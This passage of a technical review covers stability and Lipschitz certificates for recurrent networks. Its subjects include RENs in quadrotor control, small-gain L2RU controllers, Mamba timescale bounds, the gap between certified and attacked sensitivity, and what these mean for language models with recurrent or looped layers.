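Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, applied the idea to a real quadrotor. The quadrotor had to follow fast trajectories, some of which require more thrust than its rotors can produce. They started with an established flight controller that corrects position and velocity errors in proportion to their size, and added an acyclic REN with 32 states and 256 neurons. The REN receives the upcoming reference states and the difference between the measured state and a model's one-step prediction, and outputs a correction to the commanded acceleration.

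They trained it entirely in simulation, on 100,000 looping trajectories with random forces and torques. The table gives position errors in metres over 30 simulated trajectories, excluding crashed flights, and the number of crashes in brackets. Model predictive control, the third method, plans ahead by solving an optimization problem at every step.

| change from the model | original controller | model predictive control | with REN |
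| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% more drag | 0.74 (2) | 0.73 (0) | 0.67 (0) |
| 30% more mass | 0.89 (2) | 0.78 (3) | 0.62 (0) |
| 30% less mass | 0.71 (1) | 0.73 (1) | 0.59 (0) |
| 10 N outside force | 0.33 (0) | 0.29 (0) | 0.22 (0) |
| 15 N outside force | 0.65 (2) | 0.71 (8) | 0.34 (1) |

The REN was trained with outside forces of up to 20 N, and the original controller has no term that cancels a steady force, so the last two rows favour the REN. On three trajectories beyond the rotors' limits, the REN improved on the original controller by at least 40%, but model predictive control was more accurate on two of them. Computing a command took 0.6 ms with the REN, compared with about 3 ms for model predictive control.

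Pries and Ryll also tested the controller on hardware, flying a racing course in strong wind with an onboard computer and without retraining. The version with the REN stayed closer to the course than the other two.

Pries and Ryll claim "universal stability guarantees" in their abstract, but their proof covers only the nominal case, with an exact model, a fully measured state and an original controller that makes the loop contract. The last assumption can't hold for arbitrarily large disturbances, because the rotors produce at most 34 N in total and a steady sideways force above about 33 N would carry the 0.72 kg aircraft away under any controller. They acknowledge that model error creates a feedback path through the REN, which then needs a Lipschitz bound, but they report no such bound for the network they flew. The flight is good evidence that the controller works in practice, but the proof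 does not extend to the real aircraft.

### Controllers with a prescribed gain

Zakwan and colleagues use the small-gain condition directly. For a plant with gain at most γ̂, they train an L2RU whose gain stays below 1/γ̂ whatever its weights. The guarantee holds even if the plant differs from its model, as long as the plant's gain is at most γ̂. However, the plant must already be stable, and the guarantee is weaker than contraction. Disturbances of finite total energy produce responses of finite energy, but two runs need not converge to each other.

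The certificate is valid only if γ̂ is a true upper bound on the amplification. Zakwan and colleagues point out that experiments usually give only lower bounds, because a test finds the strongest amplification among the inputs tried.

Zakwan and colleagues simulated four wheeled robots that had to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. They computed a plant gain of 18.573 and trained a three-layer L2RU with a gain limit just below 1/18.573, or about 0.054. The robots reached their goals without collisions. Zakwan and colleagues concluded that the limit caused no appreciable loss, but they did not show a controller without the limit for comparison. The controller's actual gain may have been below the limit, because it uses the fast diagonal construction, which stayed well below its permitted gain when Massai and colleagues tested it on a linear system.

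A more serious problem with the certificate is that the robot model, as printed, has no finite gain. Each new position is the old position plus a multiple of the commanded velocity, so after n steps at constant speed, the ratio of the size of the position sequence to that of the input sequence is roughly proportional to n. No positive gain limit on the L2RU would therefore satisfy the small-gain condition. The figure of 18.573 must belong to a different system, perhaps one in which another controller already holds the robots in place.

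## How close certified bounds come to measured sensitivity

A small-gain condition requires an upper bound on how strongly a component amplifies changes in its input, but tests of a physical machine give only lower bounds. For a network with known equations, we can compute both. A proof gives an upper bound, called a certificate, on the ratio of output change to input change. A search for a pair of inputs with a large ratio gives a lower bound. The true sensitivity is the largest possible ratio and lies between the two bounds, so the certificate overstates it by at most a factor of the upper bound divided by the lower bound.

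Sensitivity is usually measured with a gradient attack. Revay and colleagues start with two input sequences u and v and an initial state, then adjust all three by gradient ascent to increase the ratio ‖y_u − y_v‖/‖u − v‖, where y_u and y_v are the corresponding outputs. The search may stop at a local maximum, so a large gap between the certified bound and the ratio found can mean either that the bound is loose or that the attack missed a larger ratio.

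The one-neuron network x(t+1) = tanh(0.8 x(t) + u(t)) shows how much measured sensitivity depends on the attack. Its smallest valid Lipschitz bound is 5. Near the zero state, a small constant change of input gives a ratio of output change to input change of 3.1 over 10 steps and 4.8 over 100. But a search that stays near a constant input of 1, where tanh is almost flat, finds a ratio of only about 0.12, which would make the exact bound look 40 times too large.

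### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay and colleagues attacked the RENs that they had trained on the F-16 vibration data with a prescribed Lipschitz bound γ.

| prescribed γ | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| acyclic REN, attack value | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 |
| acyclic REN, γ ÷ attack value | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 1.65 |
| general REN, attack value | 9.1 | 17.1 | 36.0 | 44.6 | 57.9 |
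| general REN, γ ÷ attack value | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 1.73 |

For γ up to 40, the certified bound exceeds the true sensitivity by at most 17%. No method of proof could lower these bounds by much, because the attacks found inputs for which the sensitivity nearly reaches them.

The wider gaps at 60 and 100 are harder to interpret, since the acyclic REN with no prescribed bound had a measured sensitivity of 91. That network's true gain may be above 100, which would rule it out at γ = 100, or it may be below 100 but this can't be proved with the matrix inequality. The smallest γ that the inequality certifies for this network would help distinguish the two cases, but Revay and colleagues do not report it.

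They also compared four models on the same data under an attack that kept ‖Δu‖ below 0.05, and found gains of 980, 290, 37 and 8.6. The two largest belong to the unconstrained networks, most likely 980 to the RNN and 290 to the LSTM, since the RENs typically had about a tenth of the RNN's sensitivity on this benchmark. The other two fit the acyclic RENs with bounds of 40 and 10, whose attack values in the table are 36.7 and 8.8. At these gains, an input change of size 0.05 changes the RNN's output by 49. It changes the output of the REN with the bound of 10 by 0.43, and the certified limit is 0.5.

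The RNN and the LSTM have no certificate, so the measured values of 980 and 290 are only lower limits on their sensitivity. The difference was even larger on the Wiener–Hammerstein benchmark, where the RENs had about 1% of the RNN's measured sensitivity.

### Earlier analyses of Mamba

In the weighted-average form given earlier, each scalar state of a Mamba layer, which Humphries and Midgley call a cell, obeys

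h(t) = a(t) h(t−1) + (1 − a(t)) c(t),  a(t) = e^(−λτ(t)).

A change of input affects both the target c(t) and, through the timescale τ(t), the multiplier a(t).

*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) studies the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which a tiny gap between two states grows. A positive exponent means the gap grows exponentially. For one cell, the derivative of h(T) with respect to h(0) is the product of all the multipliers a(t), so the exponent is −λ times the average timescale and can't be positive.

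This calculation holds the selection fixed, meaning that both runs use the same timescales and input weights. That is correct for two copies that receive the same input, but if the inputs differ, it leaves out the change in a(t). For example, with λ = 1, an old state of 1 and a target of −1, raising τ alone from 0.1 to 0.11 lowers the next state from 0.810 to 0.792.

Halloran and colleagues wanted to know whether Mamba tolerates 16-bit arithmetic. Rounding slightly changes the inputs and timescales at every step, and the Lyapunov exponent doesn't bound how these changes add up. For example, a running sum has an exponent of zero, but its input errors can accumulate without limit.

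The experiments are more reassuring than the theorem. They compared Mamba language models with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Switching from 32-bit numbers to the 16-bit format FP16 changed accuracy by an average of 0.10 percentage points for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia. With bfloat16, the changes were 0.48 and 0.41 points. These average changes in accuracy may hide much larger changes in individual states.

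Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, let the timescale depend on the input. They prove that bounded inputs keep the state bounded. They also bound the effect of an input change by two terms, and this bound grows linearly with sequence length.

### Why the bound grows with length

Let h and h̃ be the states of the same cell in two runs, and mark the other quantities of the second run in the same way. Subtracting one update from the other gives the gap e = h − h̃:

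e(t) = a(t) e(t−1) + (1 − a(t)) (c(t) − c̃(t)) + (a(t) − ã(t)) (h̃(t−1) − c̃(t)).

The first term is the old gap, which shrinks. The second is the difference between the targets, with the same weight as the target itself. The last term comes from the change in timescale. If the second run's starting state and targets are all at most M in size, so are its later states, and the last bracket is therefore at most 2M.

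Cao and colleagues bound the change in timescale additively, by |τ(t) − τ̃(t)| ≤ d. The slope of e^(−λτ) never exceeds λ in size, so a and ã differ by at most λd, and each step can add up to 2Mλd to the gap between the states. If timescales can be arbitrarily short, a(t) can be so close to 1 that earlier contributions hardly fade, and the bound after T steps is 2MλdT. With M = λ = 1 and d = 0.0001, the bound exceeds 2 after 10,000 steps. It is then useless if the first run's targets also lie between −1 and 1, because both states stay in that range and can't differ by more than 2.

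A positive lower limit (floor) τ_min on the timescale stops the growth, and the total levels off near 2Md/τ_min. In the same example, a floor of 0.001 gives a total of 0.2, but the floor of about 10⁻²¹ that Humphries and Midgley certified for their softplus model gives 2 × 10¹⁷.

The additive condition permits large gaps. Suppose two runs have timescales of 0.000001 and 0.0001, which differ by less than d. If both start at 1 and move toward −1, then after 5,000 steps the first has moved by 0.01 and the second by 0.79. In Mamba, however, a small change of input can't produce this hundredfold difference in timescale, because τ is the softplus of a number z, and changing z by ζ multiplies τ by at most e^ζ. Going from 0.000001 to 0.0001 would take a change in z of about 4.6.

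### The log-timescale bound

Humphries and Midgley therefore limit the ratio of the timescales instead of their difference. They require |log τ(t) − log τ̃(t)| ≤ ρ at every step, so ρ = 0.01 allows a change of about 1%. The key is a lemma about the multipliers. For any x > 0 and x̃ = xeˢ with |s| ≤ ρ,

|e^(−x) − e^(−x̃)| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)(1 − e^(−x)).

With x = λτ(t), 1 − e^(−x) equals 1 − a(t), the weight on the cell's target. A given relative change in timescale therefore changes the multiplier by at most a fixed fraction of that weight.

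To prove the lemma, let m(y) = (1 − e^(−y))/y. This is the slope of the line from the origin to the curve 1 − e^(−y). The curve flattens as y grows, so m is decreasing. If x̃ ≥ x, then

e^(−x) − e^(−x̃) = x̃ m(x̃) − x m(x) ≤ (x̃ − x) m(x) = (eˢ − 1)(1 − e^(−x)).

If x̃ < x, then m(x̃) ≥ m(x), and the same steps give

e^(−x̃) − e^(−x) ≤ (x − x̃) m(x) = (1 − eˢ)(1 − e^(−x)).

Since s is negative here, 1 − eˢ is smaller than e^(−s) − 1, which is at most e^ρ − 1. This completes the proof.

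The two measures differ most at short timescales. At λτ = 0.0001, changing log τ by 0.1 changes the multiplier by at most 0.105 times the target's weight, while adding 0.01 to λτ changes it by 99.5 times that weight.

Putting the lemma into the equation for the gap, and writing η for the largest difference between the targets, gives

|e(t)| ≤ a(t) |e(t−1)| + (1 − a(t)) E,  E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

This has the same form as the cell's update, with E as the target, so two runs that start together stay within E of each other at every sequence length. E is the radius of the tube described earlier, and the bound needs no floor. For the update in Mamba's released code, Humphries and Midgley prove a similar bound for runs that start at zero, if the timescale has an upper limit.

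### How much the cell bound could improve

An example limits how much anyone could improve this bound using only M, η and ρ. Let the targets in both runs alternate between M and −M, so that η = 0. The first run uses a timescale e^ρ times longer when the target is M than when it is −M, and the second run does the opposite. If all the timescales are very short, each state settles close to the average of its targets, weighted by timescale. With q = e^ρ, these averages are M(q − 1)/(q + 1) and minus that number, so the gap approaches

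2M(q − 1)/(q + 1) = 2M tanh(ρ/2).

For general η, the construction approaches η + 2M tanh(ρ/2). The theorem's bound is at most e^ρ + 1 times this value, a factor close to 2 when ρ is small. With M = 1 and η = 0, the bound at ρ = 0.01 is 0.0201, and the construction approaches 0.01. The bound is looser for larger ρ. At ρ = 0.5 it is 1.30, while the construction approaches 0.49. Once the timescales can differ by more than a factor of 2, the simple limit 2M + η is tighter than the theorem's bound.

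Humphries and Midgley also ran a gradient search over pairs of runs. It found no gap larger than the one in the example, and from random starting points it came within 0.4% of that gap on the longest sequences. The example may therefore be the worst case, but they have not proved it.

The improvement over Cao and colleagues comes from using different information about the timescales. If one knows only an additive limit d and a floor τ_min, one can set ρ = log(1 + d/τ_min), and the two bounds then differ by less than 2% at the floors of the trained model with a bounded timescale. The log bound is tighter when one derives ρ directly from the change in z. Humphries and Midgley show that a lemma of Cao and colleagues also leads to the new bound for runs with a common start, after a change of time variable that aligns the steps of the two runs.

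### From one cell to a whole block

A Mamba block contains many cells and several other operations. Humphries and Midgley's two small models, one with limited timescales and one with softplus, each had two blocks of 2,048 cells. Both were trained on one day of order book data, which records the outstanding offers to buy and sell a security. Each model took 100 consecutive updates as input and predicted the price change over the next 100.

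Each block begins by normalizing its input, which confines it to a known bounded set. Interval arithmetic carries this set through the block to give a range for every intermediate quantity, including the M of each cell. Humphries and Midgley then follow a small change in the normalized input through each stage, using the worst slope within these ranges, so the certificate holds for every possible input. The table gives the certified bound on the change in the block's output, before the layer's skip connection, per unit change in its normalized input. The additive columns use the kind of bound that Cao and colleagues prove.

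| model and block | log bound, any length | additive bound, 5,000 steps, no floor | additive bound, certified floor, unlimited length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| limited timescale, first | 9.34 × 10⁶ | 5.04 × 10⁹ | 2.16 × 10⁸ |
| limited timescale, second | 6.08 × 10⁶ | 3.27 × 10⁹ | 1.37 × 10⁸ |
| softplus, first | 1.85 × 10⁷ | 3.59 × 10¹¹ | 3.93 × 10²⁶ |
| softplus, second | 1.46 × 10⁷ | 2.87 × 10¹¹ | 4.11 × 10²² |

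With limited timescales, the additive bound is tighter than the log bound for at most the first 8 steps. With its floor, the additive bound levels off at 22 to 23 times the log bound, a ratio that depends mainly on the chosen range of timescales. With softplus, the additive bound is looser than the log bound at every length.

The log bound is still very large. Humphries and Midgley attacked the blocks on sequences of 10 to 5,000 steps and found slopes of roughly 2 to 60, while the certified bounds were in the millions. The bounds were between 3.06 × 10⁵ and 3.23 × 10⁶ times the slopes the attacks found.

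A certificate of this size is of little use in a feedback loop. If a controller had a certified gain of 9 million, the small-gain condition would guarantee stability only for machines with a gain below about one ten-millionth. Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar (*Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control*, 2026) already use Mamba networks inside a controller to predict a machine's response, and they tested the controller on a physical laboratory device. They analyse Lipschitz bounds for the network, but their evidence that the loop is stable comes from tests.

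### Where the slack arises

To find where the certified bound is loose, Humphries and Midgley compared the certified change after each stage with the largest change that random perturbations produced there. These are the ratios for the first block of the model with limited timescales.

| stage | certified change ÷ largest change found |
| --- | --- |
| input to the cells, u | 8.2 |
| input weight, B | 134 |
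| target, c = Bu/λ | 537 |
| state, h | 15,400 |
| readout, y | 324,000 |
| block output | 46,500,000 |

The last ratio is larger than the ratio from the attacks because random perturbations are a weaker search. In both models, the largest increase comes from the final gate and output projection, which together multiply the ratio by 98 to 147. The step from target to state multiplies it by 18 to 39, and the readout by 14 to 29. Little of the increase from target to state comes from the cell theorem, whose bound is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible for small changes. Most of that increase must come from worst-case values of M, η and ρ that the tested inputs do not reach together, or from the weakness of the random search.

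Interval arithmetic loses accuracy when one quantity appears twice. Suppose a lies between 0.90 and 0.99, and both h and c lie between −1 and 1. The average ah + (1 − a)c then also lies between −1 and 1. A program that treats the two appearances of a as unrelated combines the largest a, 0.99, with the largest 1 − a, 0.10, and gets an upper bound of 1.09. If the step is repeated until the range stops growing, the bound reaches 10. On the trained model with limited timescales, this method gave state ranges about 95 times too wide. Humphries and Midgley avoid this loss by using the weighted-average form, but similar losses remain at other stages. For example, the readout adds 16 states per channel, and the bound assumes that they can all take their worst values at once.

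Most of the slack disappears if the bound only has to hold near one known input, because the actual states, targets and timescales can then replace their worst-case ranges. For input changes of up to 0.0001, this local bound was at most 12.7 times the attack value. The log-timescale lemma contributed almost nothing to it, because once τ is known, limits on its relative and absolute change are nearly equivalent.

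The local bound suggests that much of the gap between the all-input certificate and the measured sensitivity comes from inputs unlike the ones tested. The attacks made tiny changes to four stretches of real market data, whereas the certificate covers every input that the normalization can produce. Sensitivity may be far higher at some of those inputs, so the certificate may overstate the true maximum by much less than a factor of 300,000. The normalization's own sensitivity, for example, was at most 3.9 on the real inputs but about 653 on a constant one, so a certificate for the block's raw input would have to allow for the larger figure.

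### Bounds imposed in training and bounds computed afterwards

The REN's bounds were within 17% of the attack values for γ up to 40, while the Mamba certificates were at least 300,000 times the attack values. One reason for the difference is that a prescribed bound restricts training. If a gain of 90 would fit the data best but the bound is 20, training pushes the network's gain toward 20, and an attack finds a value close to that. A bound that does not restrict training can stay loose, as the REN results at γ = 100 suggest. Equilibrium layers trained on handwritten digits show the same pattern, with a bound 1.09 times the largest sensitivity found at γ = 0.2 and 1.72 times at γ = 5.

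Training a REN also adjusts the proof, because the metric P and the multipliers Λ come from the same free parameters as the weights. Gradient descent can therefore find weights and a proof that fit each other. The REN's matrix inequality covers the whole network at once, so an increase in one part can offset a decrease in another. The Mamba models' training did not reward weights that are easy to certify, and their certificate multiplies and adds worst cases stage by stage.

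A Mamba block also differs from a REN in that it multiplies signals together. Its sensitivity therefore depends on how large those signals can become, and the certificate has to be calculated for their largest possible values.

These explanations are plausible, but the two sets of results can't distinguish between them because the experiments differed in several ways. The RENs modelled aircraft vibrations, while the Mamba models predicted prices. The REN figures are for a complete network and measure changes by the root of the summed squares over the whole sequence. The Mamba figures are for one block and use the largest change in any coordinate at any step. These measures can give different gains even for the same linear filter. For example, u(t) + u(t−1) − u(t−2) has a gain of about 2.24 by the first measure and 3 by the second. The attacks on the RENs could also choose both input sequences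 freely, while those on the Mamba blocks stayed close to recorded data.

A fairer test would use the same architecture, task and norm throughout. One could train a REN with no prescribed bound, certify it afterwards, and compare it with a second REN trained under the certified bound. For Mamba, one could add the block certificate to the training loss and measure how far the certified bound falls before accuracy drops.

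## Whether the approach could extend to language models

Some language models already contain recurrent layers. Falcon-Mamba-7B consists of recurrent Mamba blocks and has no attention, the operation that lets each token (a word or piece of a word) in a transformer look up any earlier token directly. Hybrid models alternate recurrent layers with attention. The recurrent layers are Mamba in AI21 Labs' Jamba (2024) and Gated DeltaNet in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025). *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) describes growing use of state-space language models in products, from conversational assistants to code completion. The companies that sell the strongest models do not publish their full designs, so outsiders can't tell how many of those models contain recurrent layers.

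Most of these layers compute h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t), where the layer's current input determines A(t) and B(t). If two copies of a layer receive the same inputs, each step multiplies the difference between their states by A(t). Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) write out A(t) for several designs in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*.

| layer | what multiplies the old state | gap between copies with the same inputs |
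| --- | --- | --- |
| LRU | fixed numbers inside the unit circle | shrinks at a fixed rate |
| Mamba, Mamba2, GLA | numbers between 0 and 1, set by the input | shrinks, but no single rate holds for all inputs |
| DeltaNet | I − βkkᵀ, with β between 0 and 1 | shrinks in the direction k and stays the same in others |
| Gated DeltaNet | DeltaNet's matrix times a gate between 0 and 1 | shrinks, but no single rate holds for all inputs |
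| sLSTM | a nonlinear update | no guarantee |

DeltaNet's state is a matrix that works like a small lookup table. Each token supplies a key k of length 1, a value v and a strength β, which sets how far the layer moves the value stored under k toward v. Two different states that receive the same inputs never move further apart, but they don't always converge. If every token had the same key, differences between the states in directions perpendicular to that key would never fade, so DeltaNet is not contracting in general.

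### Why stable layers do not make a stable model

Stacking layers preserves part of the guarantee. If every layer contracts at a fixed rate and has finite sensitivity to its inputs, the stack is a one-way chain of contracting systems, so the effect of its starting state fades when the text is fixed. Bounding the stack's response to a change in the text is harder.

Selection is one obstacle, because it multiplies signals that all depend on the input. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) write a Mamba layer's output as a sum over tokens. The current token x contributes (xᵀSx) τ(x) x, where S is a trained matrix and τ is the timescale. If τ stayed fixed, doubling x would multiply this term by eight. The term's slope grows with the size of the input, so no single Lipschitz bound holds for all inputs.

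Normalization bounds the inputs but can be very sensitive, as the Mamba certificates showed. It usually divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square size, with a small number ε added under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The slope at zero is then 1/√ε, or 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

Skip connections, as in the L2RU, compute x + block(x). If each of 48 blocks is 1-Lipschitz, the Lipschitz bound for the whole stack is 2⁴⁸, about 3 × 10¹⁴. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses a remedy from earlier work that replaces the sum with a weighted average, ((N − 1)x + block(x))/N, for N layers. With 1-Lipschitz blocks, the bound is then 1 at any depth. If each of 48 blocks has a bound of 2, the bound for the stack is about 2.7 with the average and 3⁴⁸ with the plain sum.

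Attention raises a different problem, because it stores every earlier token in a cache that grows with the text. A difference in the first entry stays in the cache and can affect later outputs at full strength after any delay. A hybrid model, which combines attention with recurrent layers, can therefore retain the effect of early inputs indefinitely, even if all its recurrent layers contract. Standard attention also has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs. For example, a query q that attends to two stored numbers, s and −s, can return s·tanh(qs), whose slope at q = 0 is s², which grows without limit as s increases.

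A language model chooses a token at each step, and that token becomes its next input. The choice has no finite Lipschitz bound, so feeding it back can drive apart the states of a network that contracts under a fixed input sequence. For example, x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.5 u(t) contracts at rate 0.5. If u(t) is the sign of x(t), however, two copies started at 0.001 and −0.001 approach 1 and −1. The gap between them grows from 0.002 to almost 2, and it would grow just as large if they had started closer together on either side of zero.

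Choosing tokens at random softens the jump, since the probabilities change smoothly. Suppose two copies of a model have produced the same text so far, but a difference in their states gives them a 1% chance of choosing different next tokens, even when their random draws match as closely as possible. If that chance stays at 1%, the probability that their texts differ within 100 tokens is up to 63%. If it shrinks by a tenth with each token because the difference in their states fades, the probability that the texts ever differ is at most 10%. Contraction would therefore be useful, but only if nothing else in the model preserved the difference.

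Measurements on trained models also suggest that the decay within a layer doesn't determine which tokens matter to the whole model. Mabrok and Zafari found that recent tokens had the most influence in three Mamba language models, as one would expect from fading memory. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first token attracts the others as they pass through the layers of Falcon-Mamba-7B, and that this concentration dominates in the later layers. The two studies measured different things in different models, so they don't contradict each other.

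### What a small Lipschitz bound costs a transformer

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers while limiting the norm of every weight matrix. They removed layer normalization, used averaged skip connections, and rescaled attention so that it has a Lipschitz bound when its inputs are bounded. They combined the bounds of the parts into a bound for the whole model. Their main models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text.

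| Lipschitz bound | training tokens | accuracy | loss | largest activation seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (standard model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

The losses correspond to perplexities of about 156 for the model with a bound of 10 and 27 for the standard model. This gap is far larger than the one Miller and Hardt found between their stable and unconstrained LSTMs. The model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ matched the standard one, but it needed four times as much training text, and a bound that large is useless as a certificate.

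The bound probably vastly overstates the true sensitivity. Like the Mamba certificates, it multiplies the worst cases of each layer, but the small activations suggest that the model operates far from those cases. Newhouse and colleagues point to tighter methods that they didn't try. The weight limits still helped with training, since the same architecture diverged without them.

On a much smaller task, predicting Shakespeare's text, a transformer with a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, better than the 1.47 of a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully, and the two models used different optimizers. A transformer with a small bound can therefore do some language modelling, but keeping the bound small hurt performance much more on the harder task.

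Even a bound of 10 barely limits the effect of replacing one word with another. The model caps the root-mean-square size of each word's vector at 1, so two words' vectors can be up to 2 apart. The bound then allows the output scores to change by up to 20, which is enough to reverse almost any prediction. Such bounds are more useful for small changes to continuous signals than for edits to text.

### Why state tracking needs transitions that do not contract

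Language models sometimes need to track a changing state exactly, such as the value of a variable in a program. Parity is the simplest test of this ability, and no contracting network can report it indefinitely with a fixed readout margin. Many linear recurrent layers are further limited by their eigenvalues. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a network of such layers, with finite depth and precision, can compute parity at every length only if some transition matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real.

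The reason is clearest for an input consisting only of 1s, where the correct answer alternates. If a layer multiplies its state by the same positive number at each step, the state either grows or settles monotonically, and rounding eventually makes successive states indistinguishable. A negative multiplier lets the state alternate. The layer can use

h(t) = −h(t−1) + 1 when the input is 1, and h(t) = h(t−1) when it is 0.

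Starting from zero, h is then always the parity of the input so far.

Grazzi and colleagues widen the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] with a small change to existing layers. Mamba's multiplier s becomes 2s − 1, and DeltaNet's matrix becomes I − 2βkkᵀ. The norm of the transition never exceeds 1, so the recurrence still can't expand the gap between two states. A layer with the wider range can still contract, since a multiplier of −0.5 shrinks the gap as much as 0.5 does. But it has to give up contraction to track parity indefinitely, because the parity solution uses only multipliers of exactly 1 and −1, which preserve the gap.

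The networks were trained on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. In the table, 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect score, and each number is the best of three runs. The transformer and sLSTM are unmodified.

| model | parity | modular arithmetic, no brackets | modular arithmetic, brackets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| sLSTM | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |
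| Mamba, [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

Negative eigenvalues let both Mamba and DeltaNet solve parity, but the two differ on modular arithmetic without brackets. Counting modulo 3 requires a cycle of three states, and a second theorem shows that diagonal or triangular transitions with real entries cannot produce one. A rotation by 120° can produce the cycle, and DeltaNet can build that rotation from two reflections in lines 60° apart, because its matrix is a reflection when β = 1 in the widened form.

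*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies several DeltaNet matrices for each token. Each factor has norm at most 1, so the product does too. In the paper's test, the network receives a series of shuffles and must output the resulting order. Training used up to 128 shuffles, and testing used up to 512. With three items, a single layer needed two factors per token to work reliably beyond the training length, and with five items it needed four. With eigenvalues restricted to [0, 1], the networks failed even at the training length, whatever the number of factors.

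The theory suggests three factors for four items, but two were enough. The 24 orderings of four items correspond to the rotations of a cube, and any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections. Siems and colleagues found that one part of the trained network had learned this solution. Both of its factors were close to exact reflections, and its keys lay almost entirely in a three-dimensional space. Such a layer preserves the distance between any two states, so training had moved it to the edge of the stable set.

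Errors then persist, as in other orthogonal networks. If the layer learns to rotate by 120.01° at each step instead of 120°, it will have drifted by 60° after 6,000 steps. This is halfway to the next state, so its count becomes unreliable.

In ordinary language modelling, the wider range brings mixed results. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens, and training was stable for all of them. A DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters fell from 53.1% to 52.4% in average accuracy on standard benchmarks, but its perplexity on code and mathematics improved. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters rose from 47.3% to 48.2% on the benchmarks but did worse on the long-text tests, including code and mathematics.

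DeltaProduct improved language modelling modestly, and its performance declined much less on texts longer than those in training. With three factors, it barely declined up to 16,384 tokens, eight times the training length. Siems and colleagues suggest that this comes from better forgetting. DeltaNet needs at least 128 tokens to erase a 128-dimensional state, while DeltaProduct with three factors can do it in about 43, though computation grows in proportion to the number of factors. If they are right, a good language layer needs to preserve its state exactly after some tokens and erase it quickly after others, which a single contraction rate for all inputs does not allow.

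### Looped models with a stable recurrence

A looped language model passes its internal vectors through the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. The block can receive the same text as input on every pass, so contraction suits looped models for the same reason it suits the vision models of Linsley and colleagues.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write one round as

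h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e),

where e encodes the text and R contains the attention and other nonlinear layers. In earlier looped models, A was either the identity or an unconstrained matrix. Parcae makes it diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, through almost the same exponential map as the LRU.

This constrains only the linear part, A. If A = 0.9 and R, the group of transformer layers, has slope 0.5, the gap between two states grows by a factor of 1.4 per round. With the same A, guaranteed contraction would require R to have a Lipschitz bound below 0.1, which is demanding for a group of transformer layers.

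The constraint nevertheless made training far more reliable. In a test of five learning rates, the highest of which was five times the lowest, Parcae converged at all five. The earlier design converged only at the lowest rate, and a version of it with extra normalization converged at the lowest two. The runs of the earlier design that diverged had learned a matrix A with an eigenvalue of magnitude at least 1.

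Parcae also lowered validation perplexity by up to 6.3% compared with earlier looped models. At 1.3 billion parameters, it scored 2.99 points higher than a transformer of the same size on the CORE collection of benchmarks, though looping uses more computation per token. Some of the gain comes from changes other than constraining A. In a 140-million-parameter model, the constraint turned a diverging run into one with a loss of 2.97 after eight rounds, but the loss after a single round was 8.99. The single-round loss fell to 3.38 only when Prairie and colleagues also varied the number of rounds between training sequences.

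*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) also addresses the nonlinear part. It adds a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian of a whole round, estimated at randomly chosen rounds. The penalty encourages stability on the training data but doesn't guarantee it on other inputs. The ReLU network whose eigenvalues were all zero also showed that small eigenvalues don't prove contraction.

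### Contraction makes parallel evaluation fast

Nonlinear recurrences have been unpopular for language partly because their states seem to need computing one at a time. Newton's method, applied to the whole sequence, can compute them in parallel. A program guesses all the states at once, replaces the update with a linear approximation around each guess, and solves the resulting linear recurrence with a parallel scan. It then repeats the process from the improved guess. This always finishes within as many rounds as there are steps in the sequence, but it saves time only if a few rounds are enough.

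Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, show that the number of rounds depends on whether small disturbances to the system fade. The tube argument explains why if we treat the guess as the disturbed run. If the system contracts at α = 0.9 with K = 1, the guessed states are wrong by at most ten times the largest violation of any step's equation, however long the sequence is. If gaps instead grow by 1% per step, the gap caused by an early violation becomes about 20,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, so a guess can nearly satisfy every equation and still be far from correct.

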